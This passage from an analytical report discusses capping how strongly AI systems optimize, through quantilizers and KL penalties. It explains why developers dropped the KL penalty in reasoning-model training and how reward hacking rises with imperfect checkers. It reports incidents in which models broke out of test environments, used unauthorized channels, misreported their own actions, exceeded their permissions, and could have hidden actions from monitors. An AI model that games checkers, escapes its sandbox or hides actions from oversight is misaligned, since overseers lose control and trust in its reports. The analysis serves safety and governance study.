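Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see any of the search, count samples, return stored answers or inspect the final choice. If the sampling software applies the cap, the user can delete that code.

A developer could instead build the cap into the parameters by training the model to imitate a quantilizer's outputs. The user could still take the best of k answers, which brings the bound back to k/q. The user could then train the model on those answers, and the resulting looser system would need only one draw per answer. A licence could forbid this, but enforcing it would require evidence of what people do with their own copies, and the developer can't recall a copy once someone has it.

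Open weights also limit what a cap on closed models can achieve. Users who want stronger selection can switch to an open model and put a wrapper around it. Land has published his full source code, so they would not have to design their own. How many would switch depends on whether the wrapper makes up for the open model's lag, which Epoch AI estimates at about four months. Tightening the cap on the closed model reduces the gap the wrapper has to close.

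## What developers have done with limits that cost performance

No company appears to have deployed an AI system with an explicit quantile setting, so nobody has yet had to choose between keeping one and matching a rival. The closest comparable limit is the KL penalty, an optimization cap that several developers removed from the training of reasoning models in 2025. Company promises to pause training or maintain safeguards are less comparable, because they govern when a developer trains or releases a model, not how strongly the model selects for its score. But they show how developers behave when restraint delays them or costs them money.

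### How reasoning models lost the KL penalty

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The original version also subtracts a penalty from the training objective, equal to β times the model's KL divergence from a frozen reference model. β is 1/λ in the earlier notation, so lowering β loosens the cap and setting it to zero removes it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model with this penalty, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

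Between March and June 2025, four groups published training methods that omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that the penalty suits training on human preferences, where the aim is to improve a model's behaviour without changing the model much. It calls the penalty unnecessary for training long reasoning, which changes the model a great deal anyway. The French company Mistral gave a similar reason in *Magistral* (2025). Mistral added that computing the penalty requires a copy of the reference model, and that it could not justify the extra computation.

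*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offered a more principled defence of removing the limit. A reward model learns from the reference model's outputs and may misjudge outputs unlike them, which is a reason to keep the trained model close to the reference model. A program that compares answers with known solutions doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. Liu and colleagues also expected removing the limit to save memory and computing and perhaps improve performance, citing another group's experiment.

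*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of how the penalty affects performance. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several versions of the penalty and once without it. The model trained without the penalty had the best average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and its training was the most stable. A second comparison, on a Llama model, also favoured having no penalty. The paper plots these results as curves and does not state the size of the gain. Hu and colleagues also valued having fewer settings to tune without the penalty.

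Their headline figures are weaker evidence of the KL penalty's effect. The largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after a tenth as many training steps as a DeepSeek model built on the same base, which scored 47.0%. But the two models' training differed in algorithm and reward as well as in the penalty. *DAPO* reports an improvement from 30% to 50% on the same competition and breaks it down by technique, but does not separately measure the effect of dropping the penalty.

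One of those steps shows the effect of loosening another limit. GRPO stops encouraging an increase in a token's probability once that probability has risen by 20% since the start of the round, for example from 1% to 1.2%. *DAPO* raised this threshold to 28%, and the score rose from 36% to 38%. Mistral made nearly the same change. The limit resets each round, so it restricts how much a probability can rise in one round but not in total. A token can become 100 times more likely in 26 rounds at the old threshold or 19 at the new one, and Hu and colleagues trained their largest model for more than a thousand steps.

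Other developers then removed the KL penalty too. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), on training models to reason over long documents, drops it to encourage exploration and cites "common suggestions in recent works". *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO*. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (May 2026) uses *DAPO* as its default method, with no KL term in the objective. None of these papers gives competition as a reason, but their developers compete on published scores, and a published method lets anyone adopt a looser setting without repeating the experiment that supported it.

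### The developers who kept it

Not all developers removed the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept it for unusually long training runs, but replaced the reference model with a recent version of the model in training when progress stalled or the KL divergence jumped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, describes the same technique under the name ProRL. With a fixed reference, the accumulated penalty eventually outweighs the reward, and training stalls after a few hundred steps.

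A limit measured against a moving reference allows more total change than the limit on any single stage. If each stage can make an output at most ten times as likely as it was under that stage's reference, four stages can make it 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original. Someone who checked only the last stage would see at most a tenfold increase.

Resets can still protect quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with a penalty that weakens at each iteration, set up so that both methods would in theory reach the same result. Resets did best, followed by the weakening penalty and then a fixed one. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model close to the region where the previous iteration had found the reward model reliable. The experiment used human feedback, so its result may not carry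 over to rewards that a program checks.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) varied the penalty's weight, β, in GRPO and found that lowering it did not always raise accuracy. The way developers code the penalty also affects performance. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at β = 0.1, and the versions that computed the penalty's effect correctly always beat a version that computed it with a bias. Some of the performance that developers attribute to dropping the penalty may therefore come from dropping a faulty version of it.

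Developers in 2026 still disagree about whether to use a KL penalty. The survey reports that most papers include one, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that some recent work advocates dropping it as too conservative for long reasoning. All this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. *DAPO* says the leading companies conceal key details of their training, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies' current models were trained with such a limit.

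### What the removal changed

Even where developers keep the KL penalty, it is often a weak cap. For rewards between 0 and 1, it lets an output become at most e^(1/β) times likelier than under the reference model. That is about 22,000 times at β = 0.1, which matches a quantilizer with q below 0.005%, and about 10⁴³ times at β = 0.01. Consistent with this, *DAPO* and *Magistral* report that models move far from the reference anyway. This suggests that the cap was not restricting the models much, and someone who wanted a cap could equally take it as a reason to raise β.

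Yet a very weak penalty is not the same as none. Suppose that the reward is 1 for answers the checker accepts and 0 for the rest, and that the checker accepts a fraction p of the reference model's answers. The penalized objective has a single best solution. As β shrinks towards zero, that solution puts almost all its probability on accepted answers and keeps them in their original proportions, so each accepted answer a ends with a probability of

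p(a)/p.

This is a quantilizer with q = p, and its harm bound is 1/p. At β = 0 the objective no longer has a single solution, because every mixture of accepted answers gets the maximum reward. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty selects one of these mixtures.

If a test accepts both the good program and the cheat from the three grid programs, then under a very weak penalty the cheat makes up 2 of every 51 accepted programs, or about 4%. Without the penalty, a system that always cheats earns exactly as much as one that never cheats.

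The mixture of answers an unpenalized model reaches depends on the path training takes. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable probability and training follows the exact slope of the expected reward. The ratio between two accepted answers then shifts towards the one that is already more common. The table assumes that a model cheats its checker in 1% of attempts.

| Honest success rate before training | Share of accepted answers that cheat, with a very weak penalty | Effect of further training without a penalty |
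|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | Share falls |
| 10% | 9% | Share falls |
| 1% | 50% | Share stays the same |
| 0.1% | 91% | Share rises |

Dropping the penalty may therefore be harmless, or even helpful, on problems that a model already solves honestly, but it is dangerous on problems where cheating is easier. A real network also shares its parameters across problems, so a trick that works on hard problems could spread to easy ones.

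Developers train on hard problems. In the last stage of training their largest model, Hu and colleagues used about 13,000 problems that it had answered correctly in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. If a model answers such problems correctly 3% of the time and the checker wrongly accepts another 1% of its answers, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong.

### Do checked rewards need less restraint?

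The defence by Liu and colleagues depends on the checker rarely being wrong, and developers tried to make sure of this. *DAPO* rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number. Hu and colleagues excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions because their program could not reliably judge them. They claimed that a minimal reward leaves no room for reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes. This is nearly right for mathematics with known answers, because the proxy score almost equals the true value, at least if nobody cares how the model reached the answer. A cap would then mostly prevent gains.

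Code is harder to check. For *Magistral*, Mistral ran each program on 20 tests chosen at random from those available. A program that fails 5% of all possible tests would still pass all 20 about 36% of the time. When existing solutions agreed on a result but all failed a test, Mistral assumed the test was wrong and changed its expected answer to the most common result. This probably repaired many bad tests, but it would also make a common mistake the required answer.

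Evidence of loophole-seeking is strongest where a model can act on its surroundings. For example, METR found cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that the models had communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached third parties' systems. METR investigated the models' reasoning and concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

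These cases do not show that dropping the KL penalty caused the behaviour. Nobody has published whether OpenAI trained those models with one, and the company had reduced other safeguards for the test. A penalty might not have prevented the behaviour anyway. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training against imperfect checkers, points out that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty guarantees little cheating only if the reference model rarely cheats and the permitted divergence is small. If the reference model cheats once in a million attempts, cheating can rise to at most 1.2% of attempts at a KL divergence of 0.1, 9.5% at 1, and 76% at 10.

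The innocent explanation holds for the problems on which developers first dropped the penalty, but it weakens as they apply the same methods to software and to agents. To restore the penalty, a developer who dropped it for good reasons in 2025 would have to notice that those reasons no longer applied and then accept lower scores. Teams that adopted *DAPO* as a standard method also adopted its setting, which leaves out the penalty.

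### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can rewrite the policies it uses to restrict itself, just as it can rewrite a cap on an AI's optimization. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. In April 2025, the company added a clause that lets it adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check beforehand that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge the change publicly.

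Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader takes precautions only to the extent its lead allows.

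These changes show that two leading developers found unconditional commitments too great a disadvantage when rivals had made none. Neither change concerns how strongly a model optimizes, and neither shows that the company later lowered its safeguards. But if either company adopted a strict quantile setting, it would probably want the same kind of exception. A rival could trigger the exception by loosening its own setting. Because outsiders can't easily verify a quantile setting, suspicion that a rival had loosened its own might have the same effect.

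### The pauses of 2026

Developers also held back several times in 2026, at some cost. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI attributed the pauses to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It started the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

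Anthropic reported a similar step on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor issued an alert after 15 minutes and that the run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet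 Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all its research had stopped for that time, it would have lost about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The real loss was probably smaller, because other research and product work continued in August. A typical leader can lose about two points before losing first place, so it could keep its lead through pauses of this length, but not through many of them.

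The restrictions OpenAI kept after the pauses may matter more than the pauses themselves. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company's most capable models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages instead. In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives an outside estimate that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

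OpenAI groups its safeguards into monitoring, alignment and security, none of which caps optimization. Monitoring detects bad behaviour, and security measures limit what a model can reach. The alignment work includes better reward models and training against the exploitation of graders. These improve the proxy score without limiting the strength of selection.

A rough comparison suggests why a developer might prefer monitoring to a cap. Suppose that a system takes the best of 100 draws with normally distributed scores, and that monitoring adds 20% to the computing each draw requires. The same amount of computing then produces 83 draws, and the average score falls by about 0.07 standard deviations. Tightening a quantile cap from q = 0.01 to q = 0.1 lowers the average score by 0.91 standard deviations. Monitoring has the smaller effect because, with this many draws, performance changes slowly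 with the amount of computing. Monitoring also lets the model find rare good solutions, though only a cap limits harm that the monitor fails to detect.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, comes closer to a choice about optimization. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

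Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh the new model's persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorized actions. The model was less prone to what Jain called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A persistent agent keeps looking for ways around an obstacle, including ways its operators would reject, while a less persistent one resembles a satisficer with a low threshold. OpenAI chose to forgo the more persistent model for now, which suggests that a developer will sometimes give up this kind of performance even in close competition.

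OpenAI had other models to offer, which made the choice easier. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, that OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models the week before, and that a spokesperson promised others soon. The defects were also ones customers would notice, since few people want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did. The market may well have favoured restraint here, as it does when a tighter cap makes a better product. The decision would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had given up a model whose only fault was a small chance of serious harm to others.

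Developers in 2026 therefore showed restraint after an incident or a bad test result, whereas they dropped the KL penalty without any visible mishap. A cap is meant to guard against loopholes that nobody has seen yet, and none of these cases shows a developer accepting a lasting loss of performance for that purpose.

### What could hold a cap in place

To keep a cap, competitors need some assurance that the others are keeping it too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a start in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that step. Coordination between companies and cooperation between governments,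 the two parts that would slow development, depend on further agreement. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models less than three weeks after the essay appeared.

Embedded evaluators could check a cap better than any outside test. They would need more than the number in a settings file, because *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that one natural way to program the KL penalty has no effect at all. The code estimates the divergence by averaging log π(x) − log π_ref(x) over outputs x that the model has produced, then works out how that average changes as the model's parameters change. If the code treats the outputs as fixed, the expected change is

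Σ π(x) × ∇log π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. On average, the penalty then exerts no pull towards the reference model, whatever the value of β. A company could report such a setting in good faith and have no cap.

An evaluator with access to both models could avoid this problem by sampling outputs from the finished model and averaging the same log ratio, which gives the actual KL divergence however the developer wrote the training code. The evaluator would have to use the original reference model, since a comparison with the latest reset of that model would hide most of the change. The average could also miss a large increase in the probability of a very rare output, and the evaluator would still need to examine any wrapper.

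Outside reviewers have already had some access of this kind. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders can therefore find problems the company missed, but a single visit would not be enough to check a cap, because a developer can change a setting in minutes. Evaluators would need continuing access and a right to report what they see.

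The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies but commits them to less. Six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. The reported terms do not cover how strongly a system may optimize. An auditor could still test whether a company follows its own rules, so the accord might help preserve a cap on optimization that a company had already adopted, though the company could still change the cap.

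Binding law could change the incentives, because a rival that loosened its setting would face a penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer could include an optimization cap in its plan, but the law does not require one. Legislators would also struggle to set q, because the right value depends on the task and the base distribution. A rule that fixed q for each call to a model would not limit the software built around the model. A rule on the finished product could instead limit how many times more likely the whole system is to take any action than an approved reference is. This would require standard ways to choose the reference and measure the ratio, and neither exists for current AI agents.
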